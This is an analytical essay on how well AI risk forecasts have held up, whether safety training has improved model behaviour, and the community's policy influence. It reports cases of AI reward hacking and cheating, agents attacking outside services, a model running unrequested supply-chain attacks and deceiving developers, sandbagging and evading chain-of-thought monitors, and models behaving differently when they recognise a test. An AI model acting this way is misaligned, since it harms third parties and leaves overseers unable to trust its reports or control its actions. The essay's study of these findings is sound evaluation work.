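Matthews calls the work of people he met in 2015 "incredibly impactful". Chris Olah more or less founded the study of neural networks' inner mechanisms, Amanda Askell shaped the personality of Anthropic's Claude models, and Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research. These examples show that people who took AI seriously early gained influence over it, but Matthews doesn't try to show that they made a disaster less likely. He also has some stake in the field's reputation, since he now works for the funder once called Open Philanthropy,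 which has paid for much of the field's work.

### Grading AI 2027

Grading every prediction that someone published in advance is fairer than picking out the hits afterwards, which can make anyone look impressive. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried to grade its own predictions this way. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent. In one of the endings, they exterminate humanity.

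In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For each prediction, they compared the actual speed of change with the speed they had predicted, so a score of 50% means half the predicted speed. They then averaged the scores by category, which gave figures from 58% to 66%. They also reported that averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they chose the less flattering result because they thought this was a worse indicator.

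The scenario's takeoff begins about 21 months after publication and ends at about 32 months. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin at about 32 months and end at about 49, so it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of falling within 2027. The graders expected it to come even later, because they thought growth in computing power and research staff would slow.

*AI 2027* received one of its low scores for its estimate of how much AI was speeding up programmers. The AI Futures Project conceded that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high, because it predated a METR study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. But one of the graders said in a discussion on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario.

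The forecasters have also kept changing their dates. They had called 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, was late 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved that median to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed it down.

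The last change was based on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that if this is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. That is the latest figure, but it shouldn't replace the 65%, because the February grade covers many quantities that outsiders can look up. The November grade covers only one, which METR thought could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and outsiders can't check it because of Anthropic's redactions. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a similar measure and publishing richer data, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress.

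Forecasters are right to revise their predictions as evidence comes in, but revisions make scoring harder, because someone with four dates on record can later point to whichever came closest. The fair method is to score each forecast as it stood when it was published. By that standard, most measures are behind the April 2025 forecast, and the November 2026 forecast is too recent to judge.

### Problems described before they happened

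Other forecasts describe how AI systems will go wrong without giving a date. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described five kinds of accident. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. They imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, and so switches off its camera.

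OpenAI researchers had an example within months, when they trained a program to play a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. Ten years later, far more capable systems do similar things. Mother Jones reports that frontier models tend to put good scores ahead of their designers' wishes, most visibly when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, noted in late 2026 that Anthropic's newest model had beaten its rivals on one benchmark because it cheated only 12% of the time.

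Sceptics of AI doom accept much of this evidence. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* says the agents in the Hugging Face case violated instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating, though it finds little sign that they acted of their own volition.

This is a limited success for the forecast. Researchers had seen reward hacking in simple programs before 2016, so the paper's contribution was to treat it as a general problem that would matter more as systems improved. That wasn't obvious, since it was also reasonable to expect that cleverer systems would understand what people meant and stop cheating. The paper deserves less credit for another of its five problems, that systems fail on inputs unlike their training data, because machine learning researchers already knew about it.

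Some of the same people also foresaw how companies would behave. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes a 2017 interview in which Amodei, then at OpenAI, hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. By 2026 he was running one of the leading competitors and calling for the industry to slow down together.

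### The misses

Eliezer Yudkowsky has the community's longest record of predictions, and his early ones were poor. Ben Garfinkel collected the evidence in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky argued that advanced nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and would wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team could build a superhuman AI, most likely by about 2008 or 2010. Yudkowsky has since disowned everything he wrote before 2002. It is fair not to treat those writings as his present opinions, but excluding his worst mistakes makes his record look better.

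His institute also bet on the wrong kind of research. MIRI's researchers worked for years on the mathematics of ideal reasoners, including the question of how a program could safely trust a successor smarter than itself. This would have been most useful if engineers had built advanced AI from principles they understood. Instead, deep learning produced systems that nobody designs in detail or fully understands. In 2017 MIRI started looking for a more transparent alternative to deep learning, and in 2020 it announced that the effort had largely failed.

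Some more recent predictions have also missed. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, forecast human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) graded the essay's main predictions and found three on track, two open, two too early to judge and one clearly wrong. The wrong one was that openly released models would fade. The scorecard also states what evidence would reverse each verdict, which few graders do.

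Some disputes over past predictions cannot be settled because the original claims were too vague. Critics say that early writers on AI risk expected machines to follow instructions too literally, with disastrous results, whereas today's language models usually understand what people mean. Defenders reply that the worry was always about a machine that understood what people meant but didn't care. Early texts offer some support for both readings.

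In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the community's predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception". The record above doesn't support that. Mock is more persuasive when he argues that these forecasters misjudge politics because they expect officials to respond predictably and sensibly to a careful argument.

### Pinker's case against the doom forecasts

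The psychologist Steven Pinker is the best-known critic of these forecasts. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a blogger and psychiatrist who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he considers debates a spectator sport, and said that bets should be over verifiable predictions. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", including the one in which an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material.

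Pinker (2026) returned to the subject on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He quotes the ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. He observes that the authors' most likely year was then about six weeks away, but acknowledges that their medians were later. Alexander, he notes, has put the probability of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Four days later Pinker appeared on a podcast episode, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), whose published summary includes the question of where such precise-sounding odds come from.

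Pinker had given part of his answer in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He complained that people in this community start with a couple of assumptions and then reason abstractly, adding "one dubious assumption after another". If extinction requires five things to go wrong, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the total probability is 33%, the top of Alexander's range. At 50% each, it is 3%. We have no track record to show which is nearer the truth. But a chain describes only one route to disaster, and other routes would add to the total.

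Pinker also disputes what the forecasters mean by intelligence. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander quotes him as saying that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He thinks doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. He still takes AI risks such as bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained agents seriously.

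Pinker's forecasts have been poor, according to Alexander. In 2022 language models couldn't reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander said that larger models would overcome such failures, while Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. The next generation could do the sum easily. In 2023 Pinker doubted that progress would be exponential. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports that he has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not expect companies to release them so recklessly. These misses should lower our confidence in his views on how capable AI will be. They are much weaker evidence about whether a capable AI would want to kill anybody, and Alexander's better record on capability likewise doesn't show that it would.

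Another objection is that people have wrongly predicted the end of civilisation before. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as earlier expected causes, and notes that civilisation is still here. This is a reason to start out sceptical, but survival doesn't show that a warning was a false alarm, because people may have acted on it. The warnings about the ozone layer would look like false alarms too if we forgot the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. The article itself accepts that each prediction needs judging on its own reasoning.

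### What would a quiet 2027 prove?

Mowshowitz expects that if nothing dramatic happens in 2027, some people will say that everyone who thought it might has been discredited. He calls this illogical. He thinks these forecasters should lose some credibility, about as much as Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won the 2016 US presidential election. Silver gave Donald Trump a nearly 30% chance, while others thought Clinton was 99% certain to win.

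The comparison is easy to work out. Suppose one forecaster says that an event has a 30% chance of happening this year and another says 1%, and we trust them equally at the start. If the year is quiet, the first had given that outcome a probability of 0.70 and the second 0.99. Our trust in the first becomes

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.99) = 0.414,

or about 41%. If the event happens, the evidence favours the first by 0.30 to 0.01, which is thirty to one, and our trust rises to about 97%. The table repeats the calculation for other forecasts, always against a rival who says 1%.

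| First forecaster's probability | Trust after a quiet year | Odds in their favour if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 10 to 1 |
| 30% | 41% | 30 to 1 |
| 60% | 29% | 60 to 1 |
| 90% | 9% | 90 to 1 |

Mowshowitz is right about people who gave 2027 a modest chance. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and reaches 50% only by 2034. If we began with 50% trust in him, 2027 passing without such an AI would lower it to 43%. Even if AI were doing few of those jobs by then, that might not count against him, because he thinks it would probably take more than three years after such an AI existed for it to do even half of them.

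The Silver comparison is too lenient for those who went further. Lifland and colleagues now say that AI will probably outdo the best human researchers in 2027. If "probably" means 60% and the year passes without it, our trust in them should fall from 50% to 29%. Their exception for a deliberate slowdown is reasonable, but they need to say beforehand what would count as one, since AI companies had already paused some training in 2026. If someone instead gives the event a 30% chance every year and it doesn't happen for nine years, our trust in them should fall from 50% to less than 5%.

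Some warnings can't be scored. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. He gives no number, so no outcome could show him to be wrong. The sceptic Marcus (2026) gives a clear date, 2030, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, but if he is right, he will have disproved only the view that extinction by then was nearly certain. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer refuses to take predictions seriously as evidence and offers a three-year bet instead. A bet requires both sides to say what they expect, but refusing to weigh any forecast would also rule out preparing for anything new.

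### What the forecasts earn

The community's better forecasters expected rapid progress when most experts didn't, and some of them described how AI systems would cheat before anyone had built one that was cause for concern. It therefore makes sense to give their warnings of something worse more weight than Matthews did in 2015. How much more is unclear, because skill at forecasting ordinary questions may not transfer to strange ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI forecasters now match the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds.

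A conditional forecast says how likely something is if something else happens first. Every claim to have prevented something contains one, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Grading *AI 2027* shows how well it predicted the world that exists, but can't show how well anyone would predict the world without the community's work.

Accurate warnings can even count against a claim of prevention. Amodei and Olah described reward hacking in 2016 so that people could solve it, and both later co-founded Anthropic, whose newest model still exhibits it. If their warning had led someone to solve the problem completely, what they warned about would not have happened.

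## Has safety research made AI systems behave more safely?

The researchers who described reward hacking in 2016 hoped that somebody would learn to prevent it. Since 2025, several groups have measured whether training and safeguards make models behave better. They found improvements on many tests, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, but some results from 2026 showed models behaving worse. Test scores are also only a surrogate measure, like the extra heartbeats in the drug trial.

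### Training models not to act covertly

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. To reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, they wrote principles against such behaviour and trained OpenAI's models to reason about them before acting. In 26 evaluations that differed from the training, with more than 180 simulated situations, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% of the time afterwards.

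The baseline was the same model without the training, so the difference can't be due to using a cleverer model. The training also mostly stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had given it earlier, though they still found misbehaviour when they looked harder.

The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation was probably a test. Covert actions fell when the researchers increased a model's awareness of being tested and rose when they reduced it. Some of the thirtyfold fall may therefore have come from models getting better at recognising tests.

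### Ten failures and an automated researcher

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems do the safety research. Teams of five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result, and the agent kept trying for up to 48 hours.

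For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that rises from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across three to five benchmarks. The mean counted as zero if the score on any benchmark failed to improve, so a large gain on one benchmark wasn't enough. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

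For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held in simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. However, in two runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

The agents' best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers. But the humans had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

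They also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of Anthropic's alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for a training set of about 2,400 examples, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, which inflates the score.

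A monitor caught automated researchers cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%), even though reward hacking was one of the ten failures they were supposed to fix. Most of those caught had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection.

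The approach works only on failures that somebody already knows how to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that when research is hard to check, an automated research program could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Its results would look convincing, and a company could be wrongly confident that its next model was safe.

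### Getting past the safeguards

Safeguards against misuse have improved too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, has experts look for a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025). This is better evidence than a company's account of its own product because AISI has no model to sell.

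The experts still got past every system they tested. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* also reported that protection varied greatly. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so attacks may become easier again.

Making attackers do forty times as much work need not cut misuse fortyfold. A few hours of work will deter idle users but not patient ones, and an expert who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with people who could never have found it. To show that the trend has reduced harm, somebody would need evidence that would-be attackers gave up or failed. Millar recounts that some criminals had got past Anthropic's safeguards by the summer of 2026.

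### One model, two verdicts

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra behaved much better than Sol on most of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), but much worse on a test that AISI published later.

| Test | Who ran it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe misbehaviour in simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
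| Looked for a way round a warning or a locked door | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits service during very hard hacking tasks | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Harmful side effects in simulated office work, with the usual instructions | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Gave in to hidden instructions within 15 attempts | Gray Swan, a security company | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Falsified data in a research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
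| Completed an unrequested attack on outside software | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The first row comes from 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given its coding agent. OpenAI had each model redo the final step of each task while another AI simulated the tools. A monitoring model flagged Sol 73 times for severe misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, and Astra 34 times. If both models were equally prone to such actions, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 4,000 comparisons.

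However, this measurement may overstate the improvement. OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. It also found that Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information than Sol's, so the monitor may have missed more of what Astra did. The monitor's chance of catching a bad action would have to have fallen by more than half to explain the whole improvement. That seems like a large drop, but missed misbehaviour could easily explain some of the improvement.

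The testers had planted the off-limits service as a honeypot, or tempting target. OpenAI built this test after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and says it did not train Astra specifically to pass it. OpenAI warns that a zero on this test doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary. It later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over that model's behaviour in internal safety tests.

AISI tested Astra before its release, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes responded with a supply-chain attack nobody had asked for, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people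 rely on. It invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, again without being asked.

Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and the older GPT-5.5 never asked for permission, and GPT-5.5 never completed an attack.

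Clear instructions made the behaviour much less common. In AISI's earlier figures, which OpenAI published with the system card, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. The 12% is well below the later 29.2% for the same model. The exact percentage evidently depends on details of the test, so the comparison between models matters more.

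That comparison mixes willingness with skill, because the 29.2% counts completed attacks. Suppose both models had tried in 40% of runs, and Sol had succeeded in about one attempt in six and Astra in about three in four. Sol would then have completed attacks in roughly 6% of runs and Astra in roughly 29%, although neither was more willing. This can't be the whole explanation if Astra also started more attacks, but it shows how OpenAI and AISI could both be right, since a model can become better behaved in most situations and more dangerous in the ones where it still misbehaves.

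The behaviour also occurs outside simulations. While comparing seven models over 122 runs, AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack.

### Reasoning that is harder to read

When OpenAI's Astra came out, Gizmodo noted that several of the company's researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". Astra bore this out, since OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model controls its chain of thought better than Sol does and could evade the monitors under adversarial conditions.

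In one test, the researchers only told Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning. It shortened the reasoning, which occasionally let it escape detection. When they instructed it to underperform subtly in evaluations, it could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch this. They found no sign that it could hide a complicated plan inside innocent-looking text, so the danger may be limited to misbehaviour that needs little written reasoning. But Astra can do far more without any written reasoning than earlier models could.

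Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. They show that it can, but give little evidence about whether it would do so unprompted. OpenAI argues that better behaviour makes up for weaker monitoring, but part of the evidence for the better behaviour comes from monitoring.

### When the model recognises a test

Testers can't learn much about how a model behaves in real use if it behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra and found that, at the highest reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

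In Apollo's test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. If it had recognised the test in half of all the runs and always behaved well when it did, all 17 cases would have come from the other 5,000, a rate of 0.34%. That is still about a hundred times lower than Sol's 36%. Astra's stated awareness of being tested is therefore too rare to explain the improvement.

Astra might recognise the test without saying so often enough to explain its rate of 0.17%. But if it were as bad as Sol whenever it believed the situation was real, it would have to recognise the test in about 99.5% of runs to produce that rate. This is hard to believe, since it mentions the test only half the time. It is more plausible than it would have been for earlier models, though, because Astra can do more of its thinking without writing it down.

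Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In AISI's supply-chain test, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it was sure, and correct, that nothing was real, the 29.2% would be much less alarming. But models from other companies had earlier declared real parts of their environment simulated and gone beyond their permitted scope. A model that attacks only what it believes is simulated could therefore still do real harm if it is mistaken.

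OpenAI tried to allow for the problem by comparing only coding tasks in which neither model mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than the other model. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognising a test, and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that its ordinary test results had made it look better behaved than it was.

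### Safer, or merely cleverer?

A model can also do better on a safety test because it is more capable in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They gave 26 chat models twelve ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and used principal component analysis to combine each model's results into one capability score. This method finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. The combination accounted for 71% of the variation in their scores.

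They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
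| ETHICS | Recognising what is right in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for a biological weapon | −0.88 |

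Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated closely with general capability. For comparison, the correlation between one ordinary capability benchmark and another averaged 0.68. A company could therefore train a larger model, get a higher score on TruthfulQA, and announce progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

A model that repeats fewer misconceptions misleads fewer people, whatever caused the improvement. But a high correlation with capability weakens the claim that safety researchers deserve the credit, because the score would have risen without them. Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers work on the problems that will persist as models become more capable, and leave the others to ordinary progress in capability.

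Growing capability does not explain most of the improvements above. In the o3 experiment and in Chen and colleagues' main tests, the researchers compared a model with the same model before training, so growing capability played no part. In 2024, more capable models tended to be slightly worse at refusing disguised requests and distinctly more sycophantic. Safeguards that hold out 40 times as long have therefore improved despite the tendency seen in 2024, which suggests that deliberate work was responsible.

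The comparison between Astra and Sol is weaker evidence, since Astra is both better trained and more capable. An office agent that makes fewer mistakes may just understand its instructions better. The 2024 correlations also may not hold for models this strong, and they change as companies adopt new kinds of training, so Ren and colleagues ask developers to keep remeasuring them.

### Fewer failures per task, more failures

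Even if each task became safer, the total amount of harm could grow. Suppose a model causes a serious failure once in 1,000 tasks, and people give it a million tasks a year:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000 failures.

Safety researchers then cut the failure rate tenfold, to one in 10,000, while use grows a hundredfold:

100,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 10,000 failures.

If safety work cuts a model's failure rate to a tenth of what it was, but people give the model a hundred times as many tasks, failures rise from 1,000 to 10,000. The work still prevented 90,000 failures, assuming use would have grown just as fast without it. But if people gave the model more tasks because it had become more reliable, the safety work helped cause the increase in failures.

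Astra's rate of severe flags in the coding simulation was a little under half of Sol's, which is much less than a tenfold reduction. The number of actions with severe flags would therefore rise if people gave Astra more than about 2.1 times as many tasks as they gave Sol.

Failures can also become more harmful. In late 2026 AISI tested models against a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An agent with these skills can do more damage by overstepping once than Sol could have done by overstepping several times.

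The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the models had no safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the attackers a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI doesn't claim that a model could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But Sol and Astra faced the same network, so the gap between them is still striking.

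The total harm from AI systems depends on how many tasks they perform, the share that go wrong and the damage each failure does. Most improvements that researchers report concern only the share that go wrong. Ren and colleagues made a similar point in 2024, when they found that more capable models were more truthful but also contained more knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

### Would customers have demanded it anyway?

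The sceptic in the forum thread argued that any company with a product to sell would have done this work without the AI risk community, and for some of it that is very probably true. In OpenAI's simulated offices, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests and Astra in 6.8%, without the usual instructions about asking for approval. No business would keep an agent that spends its money without permission. Companies also have commercial reasons to stop a model from inventing facts or obeying instructions hidden in a web page. Training on human feedback, which safety researchers helped to develop, also made chatbots much easier to sell.

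Ren and colleagues list a version of this objection among the arguments against alignment research. In this version, "alignment" often means getting a model to do office tasks the way customers like. They distrust such arguments without data, but the correlation of 0.79 for MT-Bench, which rewards answers people prefer, gives this one some support.

Refusing to help with weapons is a more mixed case. Few customers pay for it and some find the refusals annoying, but companies also fear lawsuits and scandal. AISI found that rival companies had not ended up with similar protection, which suggests that those fears alone are not enough. The difference could come from safety-minded staff at some companies, or just from more money and skill.

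Commercial demand is weakest for tests of covert behaviour, because customers can't see whether a model is deceiving its makers. Apollo and OpenAI's work on o3 is therefore some of the better evidence that the community has changed how models behave. This evidence is imperfect because OpenAI has its own reasons to want a model that doesn't deceive it. The attack on Hugging Face embarrassed OpenAI, which gave it another reason and led directly to the honeypot test.

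Astra's record fits the sceptic's explanation well. The behaviour that customers notice improved, while its reasoning became harder to read, which matters mostly to people who worry about deception. There may also be a commercial incentive to let readability decline. Astra uses looped transformers, a more efficient design that passes calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more thinking without writing it down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts feared that other companies would take the method further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

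OpenAI is fairly confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. The company also uses significant computing power to monitor Astra whenever it uses external tools. Customers had little reason to ask for this monitoring, so commercial demand doesn't explain everything the company did.

People disagree most about interpretability research. People in the forum thread didn't settle whether companies would have paid for it anyway, and nothing they argued shows that it has made a model behave better. Some of the research has been disappointing. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that one popular technique was worse than a much simpler one at detecting harmful requests, and the team made the popular technique a lower priority.

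Interpretability research has contributed to at least one measured safety improvement. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that whether a model refuses a request depends largely on a single direction in its internal activity. People can use this finding to switch refusals off, which doesn't make models safer. But Chen and colleagues' automated researchers combined ordinary safety training with edits to the same direction to help a model resist jailbreaks.

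In a small test, Chen and colleagues also made a rare attempt to measure the value of published safety research by taking some of it away. They repeated the work on sycophancy without the initial survey of earlier papers, and the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. This was a single run, and the agents could still search the web and had presumably been trained on many of the papers. Much of that literature also came from universities and companies that were not particularly concerned with catastrophe.

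## Has the community changed what governments and companies do?

Since 2023, California, New York and the European Union have passed rules for the most capable AI models, Britain and the United States have set up institutes to test them, and most leading developers have published plans for managing catastrophic risks. People from the AI risk community campaigned for nearly all of these changes. Showing that their campaigning caused the changes is harder than showing that a training method changed a model, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

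### Judging a campaign

Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011 that the usual tools for evaluating clinics or job training are almost useless for evaluating advocacy. They compare two American campaigns, one for health-care reform and one for a limit on carbon emissions. Both had a lot of money, years of preparation, support from businesses and an agreed policy. In 2010 Congress passed the health-care law, but the carbon bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck, in which case the results are weak evidence of which campaign was better run.

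They also warn that every group involved in a victory has reason to exaggerate its part. A small victory can do harm, because politicians may feel they have dealt with the problem while opponents start to organise. A defeat can also help, as when the campaign for an Equal Rights Amendment to the US constitution failed but its supporters later won much of what they wanted in the courts.

Teles and Schmitt advise funders to judge organisations over many years and to rely on evaluators who know the people involved. This may suit a foundation, but outsiders can't easily check the evaluators' judgements. AI safety is also a small field, so the people best placed to judge an organisation are often friends of its staff, and Teles and Schmitt say that close personal ties make assessments too generous.

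Outsiders can instead use process tracing, which tests a causal claim about a single case by checking for the evidence that each step in the claim should have left. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four kinds of test. Failing a hoop test rules a claim out, but passing doesn't prove it. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a claim, but failing doesn't rule it out. A doubly decisive test strongly supports the claim if it passes and rules it out if it fails, while a straw-in-the-wind test can do neither.

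Suppose a lobbyist says she wrote a law. Her claim can be true only if she was in touch with the legislators, so checking for that contact is a hoop test. Finding her draft in the law word for word, including its spelling mistakes, would be smoking-gun evidence.

In a note added in 2019, Collier recommends newer methods that treat these differences as matters of degree. The made-up figures below show how this works with Bayes' rule for a claim we initially consider 50% likely to be true.

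| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if we find it | Belief if we look and don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

Doubly decisive evidence is rare in practice, according to the evaluation website BetterEvaluation. Collier also notes that competing explanations don't always exclude one another. A governor might sign a bill partly because campaigners persuaded him and partly because it would look good at the next election.

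### California's first attempt

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which draws on anonymous supporters of the bill, traces the bill partly to a woman Alexander knew who had been asked to explain AI risk to Wiener. Wiener had also been going to gatherings in San Francisco where researchers and activists discussed AI.

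Outside groups can sponsor a bill in California, which usually means they help write it and campaign for it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* lists three sponsors. One is the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a research group central to the AI risk community. Another is Encode Justice, now Encode AI, a youth organisation concerned with AI. The third is Economic Security California Action, a progressive group with wider interests. Alexander credits its parent organisation with the idea for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

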